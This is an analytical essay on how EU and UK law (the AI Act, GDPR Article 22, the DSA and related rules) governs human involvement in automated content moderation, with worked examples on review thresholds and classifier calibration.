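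The EU's legislators seem to have preferred to regulate moderation through the Digital Services Act (DSA). Recital 118 of the AI Act covers AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, which the Commission designates because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These systems are subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, and under the recital the corresponding AI Act duties should be "presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A recital explains a law but cannot create an exemption by itself, so a large platform would be unwise to assume that this one exempts it from those duties.

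The Omnibus keeps the same order. One of its recitals makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI embedded in very large platforms, and preserves the AI Office's power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. A change to Article 75 gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole competence to enforce the Act over AI integrated into these platforms. The Commission is therefore in charge under both laws, but Article 14 still applies only to moderation systems that qualify as high-risk under the ordinary test.

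### Tools near moderation that may qualify

Some software in or around a moderation department could meet that test, most obviously biometric software. Suppose a platform compares the faces in advertisements with a database of celebrities to catch fake endorsements. This is arguably remote biometric identification, because the software identifies people by comparing them with a reference database, without their taking part. If so, two people would have to confirm each match separately before the platform removed the advertisement because of it. This would be very expensive for a platform that screens millions of advertisements.

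The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring a person's intentions from biometric data, and such systems are also in Annex III. A classifier that used a streamer's tone of voice and face to judge whether he meant a threat could therefore be high-risk. If it made the same judgment from a transcript alone, it would fall outside the category because it would not be using biometric data.

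The employment entry may matter more, because it covers systems that monitor and evaluate people's performance at work or allocate tasks according to their individual behaviour. If a platform's software times each reviewer, measures how often she disagrees with the classifier, and recommends whose contract to renew, it is very likely high-risk. Its deployer would have to arrange competent oversight, and an employer would also have to tell the workers and their representatives before using it. Article 14 would then protect the reviewer from the software that scores her, but it would not protect the user whose post she is judging.

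The same entry covers decisions to end work-related contracts. If a freelance marketplace's software bans a translator for abusive messages, it enforces a content rule and also cuts off her work. It would be harder to argue that the entry covers a ban on a video creator who earns money from advertising, because his relationship with the platform is less like employment.

Annex III probably does not cover an AI tool that drafts decisions for the independent bodies that settle moderation disputes out of court under the DSA, though a court could disagree. The annex includes AI that helps with alternative dispute resolution in much the way it might help a judge. But another of the Act's recitals limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, and the DSA bodies cannot impose a binding settlement.

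### Draft guidelines and later deadlines

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), they have three parts, covering general principles, the uses in Annex III, and AI embedded in products. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* lists the final version as scheduled for the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The guidelines can explain the entries in Annex III but not add to them, so they could not make moderation high-risk.

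They matter more for tools like the one that scores reviewers. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare for a human assessment. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, the draft does not treat a system as merely preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, and EU data protection law counts automated evaluation of someone's work performance as profiling. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* describes the draft as allowing authorities to assess connected systems as one, so the platform could hardly avoid the rules by splitting the tool into one module that times reviewers and another that ranks them.

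None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. The Omnibus rewrote Article 4 but did not amend the wording of Articles 14 or 26. A system in use before the relevant date gets a grace period, which ends if the system's design changes significantly. A platform that rebuilt its reviewer-scoring tool around an LLM in 2028 would probably lose the grace period.

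The EU gave the late arrival of technical standards, which are supposed to turn broad phrases like "effectively overseen" into specifications, as one reason for the postponement. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in 2023. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found that no standard had yet been published that might suggest how to make overseers aware of their bias. In July 2026 the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed. Providers can meanwhile consult national guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, but following it doesn't bring the same presumption.

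### Can a law make people aware of a bias?

Lena Enqvist, a Swedish legal scholar, asked "what, when and by whom?" in the title of a 2023 article on oversight under the Act. In the final text, the "what" is the five abilities and the "when" is "during the period in which [the systems] are in use". The "by whom" is harder to answer, because the provider designs the oversight and the deployer chooses and manages the people who carry it out.

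Laux and Ruschemeier think this division fits badly with what psychologists know about automation bias. Its causes include interface design, which the provider controls, and tiredness, workload, training and accountability, most of which the deployer controls. Yet Article 14 places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider alone, and Article 26(2) does not mention it. A software firm could build an excellent interface that warns about automation bias, and a contractor could then cancel the benefit by demanding 120 decisions an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "training" and "support" in Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes they control. They call this reading plausible but don't claim that the text compels it.

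Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about the word "aware". Providers may read it as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. But a reviewer who knows all about automation bias can still accept a wrong flag late in her shift, and a lighter workload might help even a reviewer who has never heard the term. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore require measures that make the bias less likely, and they point out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider would reply that the article only obliges it to *enable* people to remain aware, and only as far as is proportionate. Laux and Ruschemeier's reading fits the article's purpose better, since a warning that changes nobody's decisions doesn't reduce any risk. But the wording gives the provider a real argument, and the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

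Enforcing the duty would be difficult under either reading. One mistaken decision rarely proves bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the flag. Psychologists usually establish automation bias through experiments with many decisions, and re-creating a moderation queue for a trial would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could study the working conditions and time stamps. An expert could at least tell from the time stamps that a reviewer who confirmed a flag on a ten-minute video after eight seconds hadn't watched the whole video.

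To show that a reviewer was wrong to follow the software, someone also has to establish what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment. A provider promises that its system will select minority candidates at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. From ten women and ten men, it picks three women and four men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is a sign of unfairness, but picking one more woman would have removed it, and the person overseeing the system may reasonably conclude that the process was fair. Similar cases are common in moderation. Before Meta's experts and the Oversight Board ruled on the speech in the Pakistani parliament, nobody could have shown that the reviewer who found a violation had deferred too much to the flags.

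Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they distrust software that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that naming only automation bias may express a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error. They warn that it could encourage providers to build systems that push overseers to disagree too often. In moderation, a mistaken override can endanger someone other than the user who posted, such as the target of a death threat when a reviewer overrules a correct flag on it. A platform that judged its reviewers only by how often they overruled the software would push them to disagree too often.

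They propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. The standards could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They mention testing each oversight scheme by experiment as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require something so costly for every high-risk system. This objection is weaker for a large platform, which already has the queue, the reviewers and thousands of decided cases to test them on.

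### What a platform could borrow

A platform that isn't bound by Article 14 can still use it when designing a review queue. Its third paragraph may be the most useful part. To apply it, engineers would write down, before launching a new classifier, which oversight measures they have built in and which they expect the moderation department or its contractor to carry out. Suppose they expect reviewers to watch each flagged video to the end, but the contract allows thirty seconds per decision. If both are written down together, someone can notice the conflict before a video is wrongly removed.

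A manager can use the list of abilities to test whether the reviewers' screen is acceptable. She can take a flagged post and try to find the classifier's known weaknesses in the post's language, work out what the score means, and reverse the decision. If she can't do one of these things with the screen, the reviewers can't either.

The stop button needs more thought, because a moderation system has no obvious safe state. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but switching off a platform's threat classifier leaves real threats up as well as ending the wrongful removals. The platform therefore has to decide in advance what should happen under each rule when a classifier is stopped. If the classifier for terrorist propaganda starts deleting news reports, the platform might send its flags to reviewers instead of letting the classifier remove posts. It might keep blocking exact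 copies of known child abuse images while it investigates a fault in almost anything else. It also has to name the people who may make these changes, including overnight.

The two-person rule is too expensive for ordinary posts but could suit rare and serious measures, such as disabling a news outlet's account or reporting a user to the police. The two people must check the software's result "separately", which matters because a second reviewer who sees that the first agreed with the software has two opinions to defer to instead of one.

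A platform that adopted all of Article 14's requirements would still owe its users more. The article deals with the people who oversee the software, and it gives users whose posts are removed no right to an explanation or a hearing.

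## When other European law requires a person to be involved

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, can give a user whose post has disappeared some of the protection that the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software alone. The legislators had cases like online loan applications in mind, but the article applies generally to companies that handle personal data, and a platform does so whenever it processes a post by an identifiable person.

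### When software alone has decided

Article 22 applies if three conditions hold at once:

- there is a decision about a person;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling;
- it has legal effects for that person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these conditions in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, since the score then plays a determining role. Otherwise SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and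 the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which a company must obey even if nobody complains.

A classifier scores posts much as SCHUFA scored borrowers, and a reviewer may rely on the score as the lender did. But a platform usually both scores the post and decides what to do with it, so it can't send a user back and forth between two companies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, still applies the ruling to moderation in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which was open for comment until 31 October 2025. Under the draft, a removal counts as solely automated if no person takes part, if the person's involvement is not meaningful, or if the person draws strongly on the software's recommendation.

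The draft relies on guidance that the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, issued in 2018. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who can only confirm removals lacks that authority, so under this guidance the removals she confirms are decisions by software alone.

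It is harder to tell whether a moderator is drawing strongly on the software's score when she can also restore posts. If she agrees with the software in 97 cases out of 100, she may be drawing strongly on its score, or the software may have been right 97 times. The Court set no percentage, and the rate of agreement can't answer the question by itself. A regulator would learn more from the time stamps and from whether she read the post before she saw the score.

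Article 22 doesn't oblige a platform to involve a person in every decision. If a reviewer really decides, the article doesn't apply and the user doesn't get its rights. If software decides alone and the effects are significant, the decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the user, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the user has explicitly consented. A platform that relies on contract or consent must let the user obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

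### Does removing a post affect someone enough?

Emmanuel Vargas Penagos, a legal scholar at Örebro University in Sweden, argues that moderation decisions do fall under Article 22, but that the DSA gives platforms legal authority to automate them. A platform could then let software make most first decisions and would need people mainly for appeals.

His argument begins with the broad definition of "personal data". A post contains a user's opinions or information about her, and the platform can connect it with her account or IP address, so checking the post counts as processing personal data. This step is sound, but it leaves out some speakers because the GDPR protects people, not companies. The news outlet that posted the Pakistani politician's speech would probably have no claim of its own, while a freelance reporter who posted the same video under her own name could have one.

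He then argues that removing a post or suspending an account has legal effects, because the platform's terms are a contract and each moderation decision applies them. This is the weakest step in his argument. If applying a contract term were enough to produce a legal effect, Article 22 would cover a web shop's software whenever it rejected an expired discount code. The words "similarly significantly" suggest that the legislators meant more serious effects.

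At the other extreme, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, told the EDPB that most proactive moderation has no legal or significant effects of the kind Article 22 covers. Meta similarly objected that the draft's reading of the article was expansive and that the decisions at issue were routine operations essential for users' safety. But a decision that is routine for the company can still matter a great deal to the person affected. Meta may disable thousands of accounts in a day, including one that a potter uses to sell her work.

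The EDPB is more cautious than Vargas Penagos, saying that some removals *could* significantly affect the people who posted. Its draft quotes the 2018 guidance, under which a decision must be able to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. Permanently disabling an account, which also ends a contract, should usually qualify, but hiding a rude comment for a day should not. Removing a single post can qualify if the timing or audience makes the post important, as with a candidate's video in the last days of an election campaign. A platform can't assess this separately for every post, but it can sort its measures by severity and treat all account bans as if Article 22 applied.

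Article 22 may also protect people who report posts. If software rejects a woman's report of a post that gives her home address and urges people to visit her, that decision may affect her far more than removing the post would affect its author. Most of the debate about the article concerns removals, but its wording is not limited to them.

### Whether the DSA authorises automation

Vargas Penagos finds the necessary legal authority in the DSA. Several of its provisions require platforms to disclose their use of automation, and none forbids it. The DSA also adds safeguards, including a rule in Article 20(6) that platforms may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

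In its draft, the EDPB partly agrees, treating the DSA's system for handling notices of illegal content as a law that authorises automated decisions and provides suitable safeguards. For content that a platform looks for on its own initiative, however, the EDPB only tells the platform to check whether an exception applies. Vargas Penagos would extend the authorisation to that content and to the enforcement of a platform's own rules.

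That extension is open to doubt. A duty to disclose automation does not obviously permit its use, and a GDPR recital refers to decisions that a law "expressly" authorises. The DSA also leaves the GDPR's rules in place. The digital-rights network EDRi (2025) asked the EDPB to stress that complying with the DSA does not in itself make processing personal data lawful. The doubt matters most for legal content that breaks a platform's rules, such as ordinary nudity, because no law requires the platform to remove it.

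A large platform that lost this argument would probably rely on its contract with the user, saying that it can't provide the promised service without automatic removal. It would then have to offer human intervention to users who ask for it, which in practice would look much like the complaint system the DSA already requires. The dispute matters more to a small forum, because the DSA exempts small and micro companies from the duty to run a complaint system. A forum without one would find it harder to show that the law gives its users suitable safeguards.

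On either route, Article 22(4) also restricts automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data about someone's political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. The platform needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. Posts often reveal such data. A hate-speech classifier that removes a believer's angry post about her own church has processed data about her religion, though the platform could reply that it based the decision on the insults and not on her faith. Blocking terrorist propaganda serves an obvious public interest, but a rule against swearing is harder to justify on that ground. Vargas Penagos notes the restriction, but it is a stronger reason than his account suggests for having a person decide significant cases about politics or religion.

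### What the courts have done with it

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, criticized the European Commission's campaign for a law against child sexual abuse material in a post on X. Other users soon told him that his account no longer appeared in search suggestions. X first replied that it was looking into his request and that its automated systems might have triggered a temporary restriction. In January 2024 X told him that it had wrongly associated his post with child sexual exploitation, as Golunova (2024) recounts in *[NL] District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*. By then X had found that the post broke no rule and had lifted the restriction.

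Mekić won two cases in the District Court of Amsterdam in July 2024. In the GDPR case, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision, including the factors behind it. According to Out-Law News, X also had to give him information about "reputation scores", labels and an internal system called Guano, which records the moderation measures taken against an account. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply, and handed over some information in August. The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, so the court evidently thought that a hidden restriction on one man's account could be significant enough to qualify.

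His other case, under the DSA, was a small claim, which he brought without a lawyer (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). The court found that X's first two replies were too vague to meet the duty to give reasons in Article 17. It also awarded him the $1.87 he had asked for, because X had not fully provided the subscription he paid for. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) called it the first ruling he knew of on that duty and "shadow banning", in which a platform makes a user harder to find without saying so. The court refused to order X to comply with Article 17 in future, because X had by then explained the restriction and had imposed no new ones.

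A court in Ghent, Belgium, has also ruled against Meta over a shadow ban. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, Meta had not told the user that it made decisions automatically, how it made them or what the consequences would be. IRIS, a legal newsletter, reports that the court found a breach of Article 22(3), the paragraph on human intervention. The court also objected that Meta had restricted the user's personal accounts but not his paid advertising accounts, which gave the impression that Meta only imposed sanctions that cost it nothing. It added that its judgment doesn't automatically apply to other breaches of Facebook's rules.

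These rulings come from a handful of cases, and the two from Amsterdam are first-instance decisions. The rulings did more to help users find out what software had done than to require platforms to put a person in charge beforehand. Neither Amsterdam ruling held that a reviewer should have looked at Mekić's post before X restricted his account.

The best-known ruling on token human review concerns Uber, which had cut off several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had examined the cases, and an Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021. The city's Court of Appeal reversed the decision in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. For instance, it had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. A platform that bans a seller or a video creator could face the same questions. It would need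 records of who examined the case, what they looked at and what they were able to change, not just a mention of "trained reviewers" in its transparency report.

### The proposed new Article 22

The text these courts applied may change. The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* distinguishes this proposal from the Digital Omnibus on AI, published the same day. Only the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, has become law.

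The EU had not adopted the changes to the GDPR as of November 2026, and *Digital Rulebook* (2026), published by the law firm Lewis Silkin on 10 November, still describes them as a proposal. Member state governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

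The Commission's version would make the contract exception easier to rely on, because a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Domínguez de Olazábal objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that automation could then become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. She works for EDRi, which campaigns against the change, and was writing mainly about payments, but her point also applies to moderation. A platform that dismissed its reviewers could argue that its service now can't run without automatic removal. Under the present text, a user can reply that the platform created the necessity itself.

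### What the DSA requires before an appeal

The DSA applies directly to moderation, whether or not a decision is significant enough for the GDPR. Before a user complains, it requires platforms to take care and make disclosures, but it does not generally require a person to look at the post.

Article 14 requires platforms to describe their moderation in their terms, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. Article 14(4) requires them to apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Article 16(6) sets a similar standard for handling notices of illegal content, and requires platforms that automate this to tell the person who sent the notice. Under Article 17(3)(c), the platform must tell the user in its statement of reasons whether software was used to make the decision and whether it was used to detect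 the content. The sentence "we found and removed this post using automated means" would satisfy that requirement, provided the platform also gives the facts and the rule it relied on.

Article 15(1)(e) requires platforms to publish reports at least once a year that describe their automated tools and what they use them for, with indicators of accuracy, possible error rates and any safeguards. Very large platforms must also break the accuracy figures down by official EU language and report the staff they devote to moderation, including their qualifications and language skills. An outsider can therefore look for a language in which a platform has many users, a high error rate and few reviewers. But the article doesn't specify how to identify errors, so a platform that counts only successful appeals will report a lower rate than one that rechecks a random sample.

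Some lawyers think these general standards already require human involvement in practice. *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) compares several recent EU laws and concludes that they in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight. Vargas Penagos argues more narrowly that a person may be crucial to proportionality when the sanction is severe, such as closing an account. He thinks the DSA prescribes no single arrangement, because diligence depends on a platform's size and resources.

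This fits the text well. If a platform's own tests show that its classifier mistakes a third of Maltese news reports for threats, the platform is not acting diligently when it lets the classifier remove Maltese posts without human review. It could fix this by adding reviewers, raising the classifier's threshold, or switching the classifier off for Maltese, and Article 14(4) lets the platform choose among them.

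Article 23 of the DSA obliges platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning and an assessment of the individual case. The EDPB thinks such suspensions are likely to affect people's rights significantly, and welcomes the safeguards because they will help to avoid automated decisions. A rule that suspends anyone after three flags, without anyone checking whether the flags were right, would be hard to reconcile with either law.

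### Stricter wording for terrorism and copyright, and extra time for news

The EU's rules on terrorist content, Regulation 2021/784, come closest to requiring human checks before anyone appeals. If a national authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, the service must take specific measures against that content. The service doesn't have to use automated tools, but if it does, Article 5(3) requires effective safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that isn't terrorist content.

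Vargas Penagos takes this to mean that human oversight is necessary whenever software flags content as terrorist. The word "verification" supports this reading because it suggests that somebody checks the software's results. But the article doesn't explicitly require a person to verify every flag, or to do so before the post comes down. A service might argue that it verifies its software by checking a daily sample. That argument is plausible for exact copies of a known recruitment video but much less so for new footage, because the regulation excludes material that people spread for journalistic, educational, artistic or research purposes, and a score can't reliably show someone's purpose.

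Under the same regulation, a service normally has one hour to remove a particular item after an authority orders it to, which leaves little time for thought. Its staff are then mostly carrying out the authority's judgement, whereas the safeguards in Article 5(3) concern what the service finds with its own tools.

Copyright law involves a person at a later stage, when an uploader complains. Under Article 17 of Directive 2019/790, large sharing services must make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified, and many use upload filters, which compare each file with a database before it appears. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, classes these filters as a form of prior restraint, meaning that they stop speech before anyone has heard it. Article 17(9) requires services to offer a complaint procedure and makes decisions to block or remove uploads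 "subject to human review". When Poland challenged the directive, the Court of Justice treated this review as part of the complaint procedure, although the phrase alone could mean that a person must review every block. A filter may therefore block a parody, and a person need review the block only if the uploader complains. That person must review the decision itself, which is a more definite duty than the DSA's requirement that qualified staff supervise complaints. The Court also held that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it can't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

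Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, a media outlet can declare its status to a very large platform. Before the platform suspends the outlet's account or restricts the visibility of its content for breaking the platform's terms, it must give reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply, though the period can be shorter in a crisis. If the outlet complains afterwards, the platform must handle the complaint with priority.

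This would have helped the freelance reporter's editors more than the reporter herself, since the declaration is for media services and a person posting on her own account may not qualify. Article 18 also doesn't require a person at the platform to read the outlet's reply. It expressly mentions human review only for the outlet, which must declare that it doesn't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A platform could have an LLM read the reply and restrict the story a minute later without breaching the wording of the Media Freedom Act, though it would then have trouble showing that it had acted diligently under the DSA.

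### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can also specify by regulation when involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

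A British statute thus sets out what EU lawyers have to take from SCHUFA and regulators' guidance. But while a significant decision by software alone is unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies, it is generally lawful in the UK, provided that the company informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses especially sensitive data. A platform that automatically bans a British user therefore doesn't have to show that the DSA or a contract permits the ban, but it does have to have a person intervene if she asks.

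The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The reviewer with a single "confirm" button would very likely fail the test. If she could also restore posts but still had only thirty seconds for each, a court would have to decide whether a power she has so little time to use is meaningful, unless ministers first settled the question by regulation.

The table sets these rules side by side.

| Law | Stage | What the text demands | What it leaves open |
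|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | No decision by software alone unless contract, law or explicit consent permits it; human intervention on request under contract or consent | Which removals are significant; how far a reviewer may lean on a score; whether the DSA authorises automation |
| DSA, Article 14(4) | Applying and enforcing restrictions | Diligence, objectivity, proportionality and regard for fundamental rights | Whether diligence ever requires a person |
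| DSA, Article 15(1)(e) | Public reports, at least yearly | Description of automated tools, accuracy indicators, possible error rates and safeguards | How to establish what counts as an error |
| DSA, Article 16(6) | Deciding on notices of illegal content | Timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective decisions; disclosure of automation to the notifier | Whether a person reads the notice |
| DSA, Article 17(3)(c) | Statement of reasons to the user | Disclosure of automation in detecting the content and making the decision | Whether a person checks the decision |
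| Regulation 2021/784, Article 5(3) | Technical measures against terrorist content on exposed services | Effective safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification | Whether a person checks every flag, and whether before removal |
| Directive 2019/790, Article 17(9) | Complaints about blocked or removed uploads | Human review of the decision | The reviewer's expertise and time |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Before a very large platform restricts a declared media service under its own terms | Reasons in advance and normally 24 hours to reply; priority for later complaints | Whether a person reads the reply |
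| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest | What "meaningful" means, subject to regulations |

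## Choosing which decisions go to a person

European law requires human involvement in some appeals but leaves platforms largely free to choose which posts reviewers see before an appeal. Reviewers can't see everything, so a platform has to decide where human review would prevent enough harm to justify the time. That depends on how common violations are, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and whether the software's scores are reliable.

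### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts and 1% of them, 10,000 posts, break a certain rule. A classifier flags 90% of the violations and 2% of the harmless posts. That makes 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 false ones, so only about 31% of the 28,800 flags are right. Checking them all at one minute each would take 480 hours, or 60 eight-hour shifts.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all posts that break the rule. If 10% of posts broke the rule, 83% of the same classifier's flags would be right; if 0.1% did, only 4% would be. A classifier can therefore do well on a test in which half the posts are violations and still fill a real queue with harmless posts.

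*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested LLMs on about 1,400 English items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Despite those misses, Hu calculates that OLMo is the best choice when no more than 5% of content is harmful, because nearly all posts are then harmless and OLMo wrongly flags few of them. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, models that miss less do better. These are small, freely available models, and some of the harmless items come from a test designed to provoke false alarms, so a platform should expect different rates on its own posts.

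In the example, engineers can shorten the queue most by reducing false alarms. If they halve the false alarm rate from 2% to 1%, the flags fall to 18,900, nearly half of them are right, and the reviewers need 315 hours. If they instead make the classifier catch every violation, the queue grows by 1,000 posts and 34% of the flags are right. That improvement would still be valuable, because the classifier currently doesn't flag those 1,000 violations, so hiring more people to check its flags would not find them.

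### Setting two thresholds

Suppose the platform decides that, under this rule, a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation. It counts a missed violation as 1, a wrongful removal as 4 and a review as 0.2, and assumes for now that reviewers make no mistakes. If *p* is the probability that a post breaks the rule, the expected costs are:

- *p* for leaving the post up;
- 4 × (1 − *p*) for removing it;
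- 0.2 for having someone review it.

Leaving the post up has a lower expected loss than review when *p* is below 0.2. Removing it has a lower expected loss than review when 4 × (1 − *p*) is below 0.2, which means *p* is above 0.95. So the software should leave posts up when *p* is below 0.2, send them to a reviewer when it is from 0.2 to 0.95, and remove them when it is above 0.95.

Without reviewers, there would be a single threshold. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) calculates it by dividing the loss from a wrongful removal by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly leaving content up. Here that is 4/5, or 0.8.

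The table shows the cost of each choice at four probabilities. In the last column, the reviewer always agrees with the software, which by itself would remove posts with a probability above 0.8 and leave the rest up.

| Probability of a violation | Leave up | Remove | Error-free review | Reviewer who always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
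| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

A reviewer who always agrees costs 0.2 more than the software alone in every row and prevents no errors. If error-free reviewers check all 28,800 flags, the total cost is 5,760. If the platform ignores the flags and leaves every post up, it misses 9,000 violations at a cost of 9,000. If reviewers confirm every flag, the wrongful removals cost 79,200 and the reviews another 5,760, for a total of 84,960, so switching the classifier off would be much better.

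Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. If a reviewer catches half of the software's mistakes and adds none of her own, review is worth its cost only for scores between 0.4 and 0.9. If she catches a quarter or less, review isn't worth its cost at any score. A platform can't set its thresholds sensibly until it has measured what share of the software's mistakes its reviewers catch.

The costs are value judgements, and other people might choose very different ones. In Yadav's main example, a missed violation costs 5, a wrongful removal 1 and a review 0.5, so the software should leave a post up if the probability of a violation is below 0.1 and remove it if the probability is above 0.5. It would automatically remove a post with a probability of 0.6, whereas the first set of costs would send that post to a reviewer. Engineering can't settle which costs are right. The people who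 write the rules have to choose them, and should do so separately for each rule and penalty. For instance, if wrongly banning an account costs 20, the software should ban without review only above 0.99.

### Checking that 0.8 means 80%

This arithmetic treats a score as a probability, which it may not be. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 are violations, and likewise for other scores. To check this, a platform can group recent posts by score, have careful reviewers judge a random sample from each group without seeing the scores, and compare the share they judge to be violations with the group's scores.

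Yadav ran this kind of check on a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, at about $0.000025 per comment. The test used 142,658 public comments, each with a record of how many human raters had called it toxic. In a sample of ordinary traffic, when the model scored a comment at 0.97, an average of only 49% of raters had called it toxic. The software in the worked example would remove such a comment without review. If the true probability is 0.49, the removal has an expected loss of 2.04, ten times that of a review. The share of raters isn't quite the same as the probability of a violation, since a comment that divides people may be a matter of opinion, but a score of 0.97 still shouldn't be enough for software to settle those comments alone.

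This kind of overconfidence is common, and all six general-purpose LLMs in Hu's main comparison showed it. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, partly corrects it by taking the logarithm of each score's odds and dividing it by a constant, the "temperature", that engineers fit on posts with known answers. Hu's temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The lowest turns a score of 0.97 into 0.78 and the highest turns it into 0.60, so either would move the post in the worked example from automatic removal to review. Scaling cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

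Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of posts, however, so a classifier that scores a news report above a real threat will still do so afterwards. A platform also has to repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the wording of its instructions. In 4 of Hu's 12 tests, just swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed which kind of mistake the model made more often.

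### Conditional delegation

Besides using scores, people can decide when software may act alone by naming the cases in advance. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 240 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants wrote rules consisting of keywords. The system would report a comment if it contained one of the keywords and the model predicted that it was toxic. It took no action on other comments, though a platform could send those to reviewers.

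Lai and colleagues had trained the model on 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Half the participants wrote rules for 23,000 other Wikipedia comments, and half for 22,000 Reddit comments, which were unlike the text the model was trained on. Each half was divided into four groups. The first saw the model's predictions while searching the comments. The second also saw which words had led to each prediction, and the third was also given a list of the words the model relied on most. The fourth had no model and wrote rules that reported every comment containing a keyword, much as Reddit's volunteer moderators do with a tool called AutoModerator. Everyone had to write at least ten rules. Participants earned a bonus of ten cents for every hundred toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every hundred harmless ones.

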